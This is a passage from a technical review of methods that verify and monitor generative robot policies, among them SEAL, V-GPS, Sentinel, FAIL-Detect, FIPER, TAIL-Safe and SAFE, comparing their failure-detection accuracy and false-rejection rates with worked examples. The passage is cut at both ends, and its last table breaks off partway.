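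SEAL sends each candidate to its verifier, GPT-4o, as soon as the candidate ends, and executes the first one that passes. If the subgoal calls for the can of soup, the verifier should reject a candidate that ends with the box of cream cheese in the gripper and pass one that ends with the can.

The prompt tells GPT-4o to look again if the target seems to be missing, because something may be hiding it, and to choose the most relevant object if nothing matches exactly. These instructions could cause trouble outside the simulator. If a shelf had no soup, for example, they would make the verifier more likely to accept a substitute.

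### When no candidate passes

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a rule for when all ten candidates fail. The search stops when one passes. The paper also describes executing the highest-scoring candidate, but this rule does not choose between the candidates when all ten score zero. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) groups SEAL with methods that always execute the highest-scoring candidate, however poor it is.

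SEAL therefore responds to a rejection by re-selecting. The robot tries to reach the same subgoal with another sample from the same policy, and it has no instruction to stop, ask for help or change the plan. A false rejection does little harm, since another good candidate can usually replace the discarded one. Missed failures are more serious, and checking many candidates gives the verifier more chances to miss one.

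Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, and its verdicts are independent. With ten candidates, these invented rates give the following results.

| Share of the policy's samples that are good | Chance that at least one of ten is good | Chance that at least one of ten passes | Chance that the first to pass is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 10% | 65% | 86% | 50% |
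| 2% | 18% | 71% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% | 65% | 0% |

When the policy cannot produce a good sequence, at least one bad sequence still passes the check about two-thirds of the time. A pass is therefore the weakest evidence that a sequence is good when the policy is least capable, which is likely to be in unfamiliar scenes.

### Results in simulation

Wu and colleagues tested SEAL on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, with 50 trials per task and ten candidates per subgoal. They compared it with the same reasoning policy without the check, with plain π0, and with π0 steered by V-GPS, an earlier method that scores sampled actions with a learned value function. The table gives success rates after training on the largest dataset, which covers 100 tasks.

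| Test | π0 | π0 with V-GPS | Reasoning policy, unchecked | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| New combinations of skills | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Different descriptions of the objects | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Extra or replaced background objects | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New camera viewpoint and background | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |

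On familiar tasks, SEAL succeeded 94% to 97% of the time across the three training sets. Its largest gain over the unchecked policy came under the changed viewpoint. There it beat the next best method, plain π0, by 17 points, but still failed more than half the time.

The results for new combinations show how much the check depends on the policy. After training on ten tasks, SEAL succeeded in 16% of these runs and the unchecked policy in 18%. With the middle-sized dataset the rates were 26% and 23%, and only the largest dataset gave the 15-point gain in the table. With that dataset, the check raised success at putting the cream cheese and the tomato sauce in the basket from 30% to 82%, but on two tasks that paired milk with tomato sauce or butter, success rose only from 2% to 4% and from 0% to 4%. The policy probably produced hardly any usable sequences for some step of those tasks, so the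 verifier had little to choose from.

Raising K from one to ten also increased success on new combinations by about 15 points and shortened the episodes, though each additional candidate helped less. Wu and colleagues attribute the limit to the policy's proposals and to occasional errors by GPT-4o. They report that the model sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object and was less accurate when objects hid one another. They do not give rates for false rejections or missed failures.

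The average computing time rose from 147 ms per step with one candidate to 347 ms with ten (184 ms for sampling and 163 ms for verification). Because these two parts add up to the full 347 ms, the figure seems to leave out the time needed to predict outcomes. It also spreads long waits over many short steps. A single GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds. An eight-second query at the start of a 50-step subgoal would average 160 ms per step, but a real robot would have to stand still for those eight seconds before each subgoal.

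### The simulator as predictor

Wu and colleagues measured success in the same simulator that predicted the outcomes. When a candidate passed, they copied its final state into the other simulators and continued from there, so the prediction could not be wrong and a rejected attempt had no consequences. In effect, the policy had up to ten tries at each subgoal, and GPT-4o chose which one to keep.

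This is a reasonable way to test whether a VLM can recognize the right outcome, but it provides little evidence of how SEAL would work on a robot, and there was no hardware trial. A robot would also face a choice that doesn't arise in simulation: it could replay the approved movements exactly, without correcting them if the can slips, or it could let the policy respond to new camera images, which might lead it away from the sequence the verifier approved.

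### Scoring actions with a learned value function

V-GPS avoids simulation by scoring actions directly. In *Steering Your Generalists*, Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues (2024) trained a value function on about 175,000 recorded demonstrations, with the last three steps of each marked as success. The function uses the camera image and the instruction to give each action a Q-value. At each step, V-GPS samples several actions from the policy and either takes the one with the highest Q or draws one with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where a smaller β favours the highest scores more strongly. The method works without access to the policy's internals, as long as the policy produces varied samples.

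On a real arm, V-GPS raised the average success of Octo, a small open policy, from 24% to 44% over six tasks. Much of the benefit came from better timing. In one task, Octo tended to drop a toy mushroom before it was over the cloth. V-GPS favoured keeping the gripper closed longer, which raised success on that task from 35% to 70%. Gains in simulation were smaller. OpenVLA's success, for example, rose from 24% to 27%.

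Nakamoto and colleagues warned that the value function might not handle new instructions and objects, and the LIBERO results support this. The value function overestimated progress on new combinations of skills, so its scores did not usefully guide the policy. Wu and colleagues suspect that its small language encoder is the cause. They also note that V-GPS scores a short chunk of movement at a time and can switch back and forth between options, whereas SEAL commits to a sequence for the whole subgoal.

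However, the 37-point difference between SEAL and V-GPS on new combinations can't be attributed to the verifiers alone, because SEAL also had a written plan and perfect predictions, which V-GPS lacked. SEAL's 15-point gain over the unchecked reasoning policy is a better measure of what checking adds.

*RoboMonkey* (2025) also scores sampled actions before their outcomes are known. It adds small random variations to a VLA's actions and uses a fine-tuned VLM to choose among them. The verifier was trained on synthetic preferences between actions, and Wu and colleagues point out that these may not track task success. They could not test RoboMonkey because its LIBERO verifier was unavailable, but they put its computing time at about 520 ms. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead uses the results of earlier runs to learn which of π0.5's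 sampled action chunks to execute.

### How much choosing can gain

Choosing among samples helps only if some are better than others. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested this with policies that predict the images their actions will lead to. Starting from the same simulator state, the researchers executed each of 16 sampled action chunks and let the policy finish the run. Picking the chunk with the best result would have raised success from 68.9% to 79.2%, but picking chunks by VLM judgements, learned values or image comparisons achieved little of that gain.

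Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* that much of the gain was luck. They repeated the experiment and finished each run several times from the same chunk, with fresh random choices by the policy. When they counted only one finish per chunk, picking the best chunk seemed to add 12.3 points. But a selector that already knew three results for each chunk kept only about 9% of that apparent gain on the next finish. The chunks were nearly identical, typically leaving the gripper within a few millimetres of the same position.

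Larger differences between the candidate actions gave the selector better options. When Gao, Cao and colleagues shifted the policy's movements by about 2 to 10 cm in different directions, the best option beat the original by up to 16 points. They then built a selector that keeps the policy's own action unless it predicts that the action will fail. This selector raised the success rate from 76.9% to 81.6% on familiar tasks and from 62.6% to 69.8% on new ones.

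SEAL's candidates have more room to diverge because each runs for a whole subgoal. SEAL also keeps the entire sequence, so if the policy happens to make a good series of choices, those choices are preserved. Luck in the simulated physics may not carry over, however. If a simulated can happens to settle into the gripper after a poor grasp, a real can may not.

### Learned predictions on real robots

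A robot without a simulator of its surroundings needs a learned world model to predict what an action will do. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robot policies and finds that verdicts that use fewer resources and come earlier tend to be less credible. One risk it describes is that a generated video shows a task succeeding when the real robot would have failed. A better VLM would not solve this, because it would still be judging an inaccurate video.

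*Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) uses a world model on a low-cost real arm. A VLM proposes several plans, the world model predicts their results as compressed image features, and a learned critic checks whether each predicted sequence is consistent over time and reaches the goal. Across six tasks, the system succeeded in 83.3% of runs, compared with 53.3% for the VLM alone. With a world model that generates full images, the rate was 46.7%, lower than with no check. This suggests that a check based on poor predictions may be worse than none, although the percentages would fit 60 runs per method, in which case the difference is only four runs.

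### Allowing the answer "none of these"

Singh and colleagues took a system that samples several actions and gave it the option to abstain. They tested it in simulation and counted an action as unsafe mainly when it caused more contact force than is normal in expert demonstrations of the same task. Without abstention, 8.6% of executed decisions were unsafe. With it, the rate fell to 3.1%, but the system abstained from 20% of decisions, when perfect foresight would have required abstaining from only 9%. By these figures, roughly 70% of abstentions stopped an action that would have been safe, although some of those actions might have failed at the task anyway.

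Disagreement among the samples did not help the system decide when to abstain. In the main tests, the system generated candidates by adding random noise to one action, and disagreement correlated at 0.98 with the amount of noise and at almost zero with safety violations. Text2Motion's filter also relies on disagreement, but between separately trained Q-functions, so this result is not evidence against it. When the system instead sampled its candidates from the policy, disagreement carried some information about safety, but a predictor trained on past violations did better.

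*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which shares two authors with SEAL, describes a closer successor. A learned world model predicts the outcomes of ten action sequences, one VLM describes each outcome, and another chooses among the descriptions and the option "none of the above". Conformal prediction sets how many options count as plausible, with a target of including all the correct ones at least 85% of the time. If the only plausible option is an action, the robot executes it. If several options are plausible, it asks the user a question, and if only "none of the above" is, it asks a person to take over the movement.

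Yuan and colleagues tested this on a real arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins. They compared it with Forewarn, an earlier method whose VLM picks an option without calibration. Each count below is out of 20 trials.

| Method and instructions | Correct action | Justified request for help | Wrong action | Unnecessary request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarn, clear | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
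| Calibrated method, clear | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forewarn, ambiguous | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Calibrated method, ambiguous | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Calibration made almost no difference when instructions were clear. With ambiguous instructions, wrong actions fell from eight to two, partly because the calibrated method could ask which bin the user meant. It made only one unnecessary request for help, a form of false rejection, in 40 trials. Forewarn did far worse on a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg. Given ambiguous instructions, it asked for help unnecessarily in 12 of 20 trials and succeeded in none.

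In the same experiments, even with clear instructions, none of the ten imagined sequences placed the object as requested in 5 of 20 test cases on the real arm and 5 of 20 in simulation. A SEAL-like system would have had no good sequence to switch to in those cases, while the calibrated method could call a person. However, the calibrated method's guarantee assumes that the imagined outcomes and their descriptions are correct. If the world model predicts that the cup will land upright in the bin but it actually tips over, the robot may go ahead without asking.

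## Raising an alarm during execution: FIPER

A monitor that runs during execution gets images of the real cup, upright or tipped over, so it doesn't need to predict the outcome from scratch. But it has to judge the run before it ends, early enough for a fallback to help.

The monitors below watch generative policies, which turn random noise into a short sequence of future actions called an action chunk. Two chunks sampled for the same camera image may differ and both be fine, for example if one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. A monitor has to distinguish these harmless differences from those caused by the policy's uncertainty about what to do.

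### Sentinel: inconsistent plans and stalled tasks

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, combined two monitors in a system called Sentinel. The first compares successive plans. A policy might plan 16 actions, execute eight and then plan again, so the last eight actions of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one. Because two individual plans could differ by chance, with one going left and the other right, Sentinel samples many plans at each planning step and measures how far the overlapping actions have shifted from one batch to the next.

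Sentinel adds up these shifts over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. Because the total can only grow, its final value is also its highest, so the threshold limits false alarms over the whole run.

A policy can fail and still pass this test, because each new plan agrees with the one before if the robot steadily carries a box to the wrong place, or stalls. Sentinel's second monitor therefore uses a VLM to check whether the task is progressing. The VLM receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It needs the time limit because a slow robot and a stalled one can look alike halfway through.

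In simulated tests where most failures were of this steady kind, the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures. The two monitors together caught 93%, but with 7% more false rejections, because either monitor can raise the alarm. When a real robot pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all ten failures and wrongly stopped one of ten successful runs. The VLM needed the video. Given a single image in a simulated box-closing task, GPT-4o classified every run as a failure. It took 14 seconds on average to answer.

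### FAIL-Detect: a threshold that follows the task

Sentinel's running total takes time to build up. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested Sentinel's consistency check without the VLM on four simulated tasks. In one, a robot had to place a square nut on a peg. On average, the robot completed the task in 151 steps, but the alarms came at step 352.

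Their own system, FAIL-Detect, learns a failure score from successful runs alone and compares it with a threshold that changes during the run. The score that worked most consistently comes from a model trained to convert observations from successful runs into standard random noise. The model tends to map unfamiliar observations far from the centre of the noise, and the score is the squared distance from that centre. Computing it took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for Sentinel's check, which sampled 256 chunks each time.

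The threshold varies because a normal run has easy and difficult moments. Suppose that successful runs average a score of 2 while the arm reaches for an object and 6 while it grasps. A constant threshold has to be above the normal grasping scores, perhaps at 8, so it would miss a score of 5 during the reach. A threshold 2 points above the average at each moment would catch it.

FAIL-Detect sets the margin with a form of conformal prediction that works on whole curves. It divides the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first gives the average score μₜ at each time t, and a width sₜ that can be larger at moments when successful runs vary more. For each run in the second group, FAIL-Detect finds the largest deviation from the average at any moment, measured in units of sₜ. It then chooses a multiplier h large enough to cover the desired share of those runs, such as 95%. The threshold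 is

μₜ + h·sₜ

Each run in the second group contributes only its worst moment, so the target limits false rejections per run, not per step.

Xu and colleagues also applied this band to Sentinel's consistency check. On the nut task, the average alarm came at step 119 instead of step 352, and weighted accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.76. Alarms came earlier in all eight test settings, but accuracy improved in only five. On the can-moving task with the camera out of position, accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.05.

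Xu and colleagues also ran a hardware test with a two-armed robot that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. When the towel started out crumpled or had an unfamiliar colour, some of the bands calibrated on familiar runs rejected every successful run. They suggest that many of these successes were slow and jerky enough to justify rejection. Even so, an orchestrator that stopped every rejected run would lose all of them. Calibrating the band in the new setting worked better, but this requires successful runs from that setting.

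### Two scores: unfamiliar input and scattered output

FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, monitors the policy's inputs and outputs. Like FAIL-Detect, it needs no examples of failure.

FIPER measures how unfamiliar an input is by random network distillation, which uses two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, so it always gives the same arbitrary output for a given input. The second is trained to reproduce those outputs on observations from successful runs. The size of its error is the novelty score, which tends to be higher for unfamiliar observations because the second network wasn't trained on them.

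FIPER applies both networks to the output of the policy's image encoder. The encoder has learned to discard details that don't matter for the task, so a change in the wallpaper should affect the score less than a change in the object's position. FIPER performed much worse with raw images.

The second score measures how scattered the policy's plans are. FIPER samples between 30 and 256 action chunks and works out where each would put the robot's hand at each future moment. It divides the space into small cells and counts how many samples fall into each one. If a share p of the samples falls into a cell, the entropy for that moment is

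−Σ p log₂ p

with the sum taken over all the cells. FIPER adds the entropies for all the moments in the chunk.

Suppose it samples 32 chunks. If all 32 put the hand in the same cell, the entropy is 0 bits. If 16 go left of an obstacle and 16 go right, the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, it is 3 bits. Variance could rank the last two cases in the opposite order, because left and right are far apart. Entropy depends more on the number of options than on the distance between them, so a clear choice between two good routes gets a low score.

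FIPER then adds up each score over a sliding window of recent planning steps, so a single odd image has little effect but a lasting problem accumulates. Windows of 25 and 50 planning steps worked best. The chair-pushing runs lasted at most 22 planning steps, so both windows covered the whole run and the sum worked much like Sentinel's running total.

### Why both scores must be high

FIPER raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. The invented counts below show the effect of requiring both on 100 successful and 100 failed runs.

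| Scores above their thresholds | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the same time | 5 | 74 |
| Only novelty | 15 | 16 |
| Only entropy | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 70 | 4 |

The novelty score alone would catch 90 failures and wrongly reject 20 successful runs. Entropy alone would catch 80 and reject 15. Raising an alarm when either score crosses its threshold would catch 96 failures but reject 30 successes, while requiring both would catch 74 and reject only five. Any run that crosses both thresholds also crosses each one individually, so if each threshold limits false rejections to 5% of runs, requiring both does too.

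The rule misses the 22 failures in which only one score was high. In 16 of them, the scene is unfamiliar but the samples agree. This could happen if someone moves the soup can and every sampled chunk still reaches for the can's old position, as π0.5 tended to do. In the other six, the scene looks normal but the samples disagree, perhaps because the can is slipping in a way that the camera doesn't show. The rule also misses a failure if one score drops back before the other rises, although long windows make this less likely.

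Neither of FIPER's scores rises when a policy confidently pursues the wrong subgoal in a familiar scene. The scores don't compare the movement with an instruction, and FIPER has no equivalent of Sentinel's VLM query. FIPER was tested on single-task policies, so the robot never had to choose between subgoals given in words.

### Results in five environments

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. In the simulations, a robot sorted two blocks by colour, placed a block in a target area, or pushed a T-shaped object into position. In the real tasks, one robot folded a rope into a pretzel and another pushed a chair. To cause failures, the researchers changed the sizes or positions of objects and twisted the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. No camera could detect this at the start, because the rope sprang back only after the robot had laid down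 one end.

FIPER used 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one. The table shows the version that the paper uses for its main results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted. The alarm time is a share of the longest permitted run.

| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | False rejections | Balanced accuracy | Average time of a correct alarm |
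|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 75% | 43% | 0.66 | 32% |
| Placing a block | 800 | 84% | 38% | 0.73 | 28% |
| Pushing the T | 300 | 98% | 56% | 0.71 | 32% |
| Folding the rope | 20 | 100% | 30% | 0.85 | 33% |
| Pushing the chair | 20 | 100% | 7% | 0.96 | 27% |
| Average | | 91% | 35% | 0.78 | 30% |

FIPER wrongly rejected about a third of successful runs, averaged over target rates of 1% to 10%. Much of the excess over those targets comes from this version's threshold, which sets a separate limit at each step. This makes it more sensitive but doesn't control false rejections over a whole run. The paper also tested two thresholds that do control them, FAIL-Detect's band and a constant threshold, and compared requiring both scores to trigger an alarm with requiring only one.

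| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | False rejections | Average time of a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Set at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score is high | Set at each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either score is high | Band | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

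Even the band and the constant threshold missed the target when both scores had to be high. One reason is that many test runs took place in altered conditions, which the guarantee does not cover. The researchers also trained the novelty networks on the same runs they used for calibration, so those runs probably looked more familiar than new ones would. The small number of calibration runs matters too. Ten are enough for a constant threshold with a 10% target, but even 50 are too few for a 1% target.

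A threshold that depends on time is also less reliable when successful runs reach the same stage at different times. A robot that grasps an object on its second attempt falls behind the usual schedule and may trigger an alarm even though it has just recovered.

Requiring both scores clearly works better than accepting either, but entropy seems to account for most of the performance. Entropy alone caught 92% of failures with a false-rejection rate of 44%. Adding the novelty score lowered false rejections by an average of nine percentage points and missed almost no additional failures, but the reduction was only one to three points in the three simulated tasks. The chair task contributed most to the average, with false rejections falling from 40% to 7% in a test of just 20 runs.

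### Comparison with the two predecessors

In the same tests, FAIL-Detect's noise-based score caught 55% of failures and wrongly rejected 16% of successful runs. Sentinel's consistency check caught 52% and rejected 17%. FIPER's main version caught far more failures but rejected twice as many successes. The version with the band is easier to compare because its false-rejection rate was 16%, the same as that of FAIL-Detect's score. It caught 72% of failures, but its alarms came later, 47% of the way through the permitted time, compared with 35% for FAIL-Detect's score and 42% for Sentinel's check.

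Sentinel's check caught only 9% of failures in the block-sorting task. The robot can start with either block, and its plans change abruptly when it commits to one. The check can score this change as confusion, which raises the scores of the successful runs used for calibration and therefore raises the alarm threshold.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Sentinel. The FIPER researchers left out its VLM because it responds too slowly to predict failures, and they replaced its running total with a window of 15 steps. On the T-pushing task, the consistency check reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71, whereas Agia and colleagues reported more than 0.90 for the original version. The shorter window probably explains part of that difference. For every method, including their own, the FIPER researchers chose the window and threshold type that gave the best results on the test tasks, so performance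 on a new task could be worse.

These figures don't show how long before a failure each alarm came. An alarm 30% of the way through the permitted time may come well before a failure or just after the robot has dropped the object. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* doesn't measure when each failure became unavoidable, so it can't show how many alarms left time for a fallback.

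### What an alarm is worth without a fallback

A detector alone does not raise task success. The FIPER experiments scored recorded runs and had no fallback, so every failed run remained a failure. Mahato and Ren similarly point out that responding by repeating an action, sending a dummy action or aborting the run does not diagnose the scene or recover the task.

The earlier break-even formula, applied to FIPER's average rates and the same assumed fallback, gives a rough estimate of when FIPER would help. The main version would help only if the skill succeeded less than about 81% of the time, and the version with the band only below about 88%. For a skill that succeeds 90% of the time, the main version would reduce completed tasks by 49 per 1,000 runs and the version with the band by seven.

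These figures are only illustrative because they apply one set of detection rates to skills of very different quality. They also do not account for harm. FIPER suggests that early alarms may justify more false rejections in surgery, while a warehouse that has to send a person to check every alarm may prefer a stricter threshold.

### TAIL-Safe: correcting the action

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes a monitor with its own fallback. When the monitor classifies a proposed action as unsafe, which here mostly means likely to fail at the task, it adjusts the action and lets the policy continue. Unlike FIPER, TAIL-Safe learns from failures as well as successes.

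To collect failures without risking the robot, Ahmed and Begum built a visual copy of the workspace from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. For each of two tasks, they ran the policy around 500 times in this copy while moving objects and disturbing the robot's actions. About 40% of the runs failed.

TAIL-Safe scores each moment on whether the target is visible, whether the scene looks familiar to the policy, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp the target. A small network adjusts the weights of these three factors during the task, because visibility matters during the approach but the gripper unavoidably blocks the view as it closes on the object. With equal weights, every successful run scored as unsafe.

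A second network, a Q-function, estimates the lowest score the robot will get if it takes a given action and then follows its policy. If the coming scores are 0.6, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, the estimate is about −0.2, even though the present moment looks fine. Using the minimum means that later high scores can't offset a low one. TAIL-Safe treats an action as safe if its Q-value is zero or higher.

For an unsafe action a, TAIL-Safe calculates which small change would raise Q most steeply and takes a step in that direction:

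a ← a + 0.05 × ∇Q / ‖∇Q‖

Here ∇Q is the slope of Q with respect to the action, and dividing by its length keeps every step the same size. TAIL-Safe repeats this step until Q reaches zero, then sends the corrected action to the robot. The search stops after at most ten steps, and the paper describes no further fallback if the action is still unsafe.

This correction needs more than accurate detection, because a detector can label every unsafe action correctly without indicating which way to move. Ahmed and Begum trained an ordinary classifier to separate safe from unsafe states. It scored 0.987 on the ranking scale, close to TAIL-Safe's 0.999, but its output was almost flat across 97.4% of the unsafe region. Following its slope corrected only 6.9% of actions. TAIL-Safe corrected all of them, although success appears to have been measured with its own kind of Q-function.

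The difference comes largely from how TAIL-Safe shapes its Q-function. Training encourages the function to peak at actions from successful runs and decline gradually around them. In a separate test from 200 unsafe states, a version without this shaping or limits on abrupt changes recovered 20% of the time. Adding the limits raised that to 35%, and adding the shaping as well raised it to 100%.

Ahmed and Begum tested the system on picking a particular sweet from a cluttered table and on putting an object in a bowl. They moved the objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30 degrees.

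| Task | Setting | Runs per condition | Success without TAIL-Safe | Success with TAIL-Safe | Average corrections per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a sweet | Simulation | 200 | 20% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Picking a sweet | Real robot | 50 | 25% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Placing an object | Simulation | 200 | 23.3% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Placing an object | Real robot | 50 | 20% | 100% | 0.85 |

Two of the rates without TAIL-Safe cannot be exact, since 25% of 50 runs is 12.5 and 23.3% of 200 is 46.6, but the gain is far larger than the rounding error. The average number of corrections is close to the share of runs that would otherwise have failed, which suggests that one well-timed correction was often enough.

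TAIL-Safe wrongly labelled 1.58% of safe states as unsafe. If those errors were independent, about 72% of successful 80-step runs would contain at least one. A monitor that stopped the robot each time would then interrupt most successful runs, but TAIL-Safe only changes one action slightly after a false rejection, and every run with it still succeeded. In the break-even formula, the fallback's success rate on runs that were already going well is close to 100%, so false rejections barely lower the overall success rate.

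The true error rate may be higher than reported. Ahmed and Begum describe the test data as held out, but the test set has the same numbers of safe and unsafe runs (152 and 118) as the data used to train the weighting network. They also report a lead time of 410 milliseconds in the main text but 23 milliseconds in the appendix. At 20 actions per second, the first leaves about eight actions to make a correction and the second leaves less than one.

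The results cover only small disturbances like those the researchers had already simulated. Ahmed and Begum report that the Q-function becomes unreliable when objects move further than in training, or when the arm starts far from its usual positions. The visual copy's predictions about contact were also too optimistic. It predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the Q-function could therefore let a bad action through or make a good one worse.

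## Predicting failure from a model's internal features: SAFE

FIPER and TAIL-Safe both needed recorded runs of each task they monitored. That is manageable for a robot with two or three jobs, but a general-purpose VLA can receive an instruction that nobody has tried before. It also needs a monitor most on new tasks, where VLAs succeed in 30% to 60% of runs, compared with 80% to 90% on familiar tasks, according to *SAFE*. A detector that flags unfamiliar situations may reject a new task just because it is new. Comparing many sampled plans works without task-specific training, but sampling is slow with large models. Drawing ten plans instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST, a variant that writes its movements as a string of tokens, 2.2 times slower.

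SAFE instead trains one detector on successful and failed runs of several tasks, then applies it to tasks that were not in its training data. The detector takes the VLA's internal features as input.

### From features to an alarm

A VLA processes the images, the instruction and the arm's position in layers, and each layer produces long lists of numbers called features. SAFE takes the features from the final layer, just before the model converts them into movements. This layer produces several lists per decision, for example one for each token, so SAFE averages them or keeps only the first or last, depending on which works best on familiar tasks.

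The researchers chose these features after plotting them in two dimensions. When π0-FAST failed at different simulated tasks, its features ended up in the same region of the plot. In one run, they moved into that region only after the robot dropped a pot. OpenVLA's failures formed small scattered clusters instead, because its arm tended to freeze or shake in particular positions. On a real robot, the plot showed no clear separation between success and failure.

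SAFE has two versions. The simpler one uses a two-layer network g that looks at the features e at each moment separately. A function σ squeezes the network's output into the range from 0 to 1, and the failure score is the running total:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

If the network gives 0.1 at each of 20 steps and then 0.8 at each of the next ten, the total is 2 after the first 20 steps and 10 at the end. Training pushes the total up in failed runs and down in successful ones. Because the total can never fall, whatever a fumble adds to it remains after the robot recovers. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, and gives a single score between 0 and 1 that can fall as well as rise. Both versions need only a success or failure label for each run. They train in about a minute and add less than a millisecond per decision.

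The alarm threshold is FAIL-Detect's time-varying band, calibrated on successful runs of the familiar tasks. The researchers did not train the network on these runs, but they also used them to choose the detector's settings, so the band may be slightly too tight even for familiar tasks.

### Familiar and new tasks

The simulated tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks with 50 runs each, and SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robots, with 100 runs per task. The real test used a Franka arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. The researchers held out some tasks at random and repeated the tests with different tasks held out.

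The LIBERO simulator stops a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a failure detector that only counted seconds would look perfect. The researchers therefore cut all runs of a task to the length of its shortest run when they compared scores.

The table shows how well the running-total version ranked failed runs above successful ones (0.5 is chance).

| Policy and setting | Tasks (held out) | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | Best other method, new tasks |
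|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 10 (3) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 10 (3) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 10 (3) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Reproduction of π0, SimplerEnv | 8 (2) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 13 (3) | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Averaged over the simulated settings, SAFE scored 0.78 on new tasks. The best other method, which compares the features with stored examples of success and failure and trains no network, scored 0.74. Much of the useful information is therefore in the features themselves. On the real arm, the score of 0.64 means a failed run would receive a higher failure score than a successful one only 64% of the time.

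People also watched the failed runs and marked when they would have stepped in. With a 15% target for false rejections, SAFE often raised the alarm before that point. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. An alarm that early comes before the robot could have dropped a pot, so it more likely reflects a difficult task or starting position. It could help an orchestrator choose another skill but gives little information about what will go wrong.

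Later comparisons suggest that SAFE's accuracy depends heavily on the policy and the task. Liu and colleagues trained a slightly modified version for four policies and tested it on the same tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 0.87 for π0, 0.69 for OpenVLA, 0.67 for π0.5 and 0.56 for Fast-WAM, barely above guessing. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real arm running π0.5. Between familiar and new tasks, balanced accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.80 for cube handling but rose from 0.78 to 0.88 for kitchen tasks.

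### When the promised false-rejection rate no longer holds

A conformal threshold guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate only if new successful runs score like the calibration runs. Suppose the threshold is set at 6 because nine out of ten calibration runs stay below it, and clutter on the table then adds 2 to every score. Successful runs that would have peaked between 4 and 6 now trigger false alarms. If the change lowers the scores instead, false alarms become rarer, but failures can stay below the threshold and go undetected.

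SAFE's tests already showed some of this, because the researchers calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones. The false-rejection rate stayed close to its target in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three. None of the competing methods kept to the target in all five settings either.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (*SAFECAST*, 2026) studied larger changes. In simulation, they trained and calibrated SAFE on ordinary LIBERO tasks and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes and instructions. On a real Franka arm, the test runs included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions for the arm.

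To address this, the researchers added contrast sets to the data. To make these, they changed a familiar task in ways that should not affect what the robot has to do. For example, they put a plush toy near the cube, or replaced "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" with "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". In some real-world runs, they changed both the scene and the wording. The policy then attempted the changed task, and the researchers recorded whether it succeeded. For training, they discarded runs whose hand movements nearly duplicated those of a run they already had. They tried adding the remaining runs to the detector's training data, to its calibration data, and to both.

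The paper reports F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. It does not report false-rejection rates, but for π0 in simulation its figures allow a good estimate. The test contained 860 failures and 1,546 successes, and the detectors caught practically every failure. In that case,

F1 = (2 × 860) / (2 × 860 + number of false rejections)

At a promised rate of 10%, plain SAFE had an F1 of 0.807. This implies about 411 false rejections, or 27% of the successful runs. The same calculation gives the other estimates in the table.

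| Promised false-rejection rate | Plain SAFE | SAFE with contrast sets in training and calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 7% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
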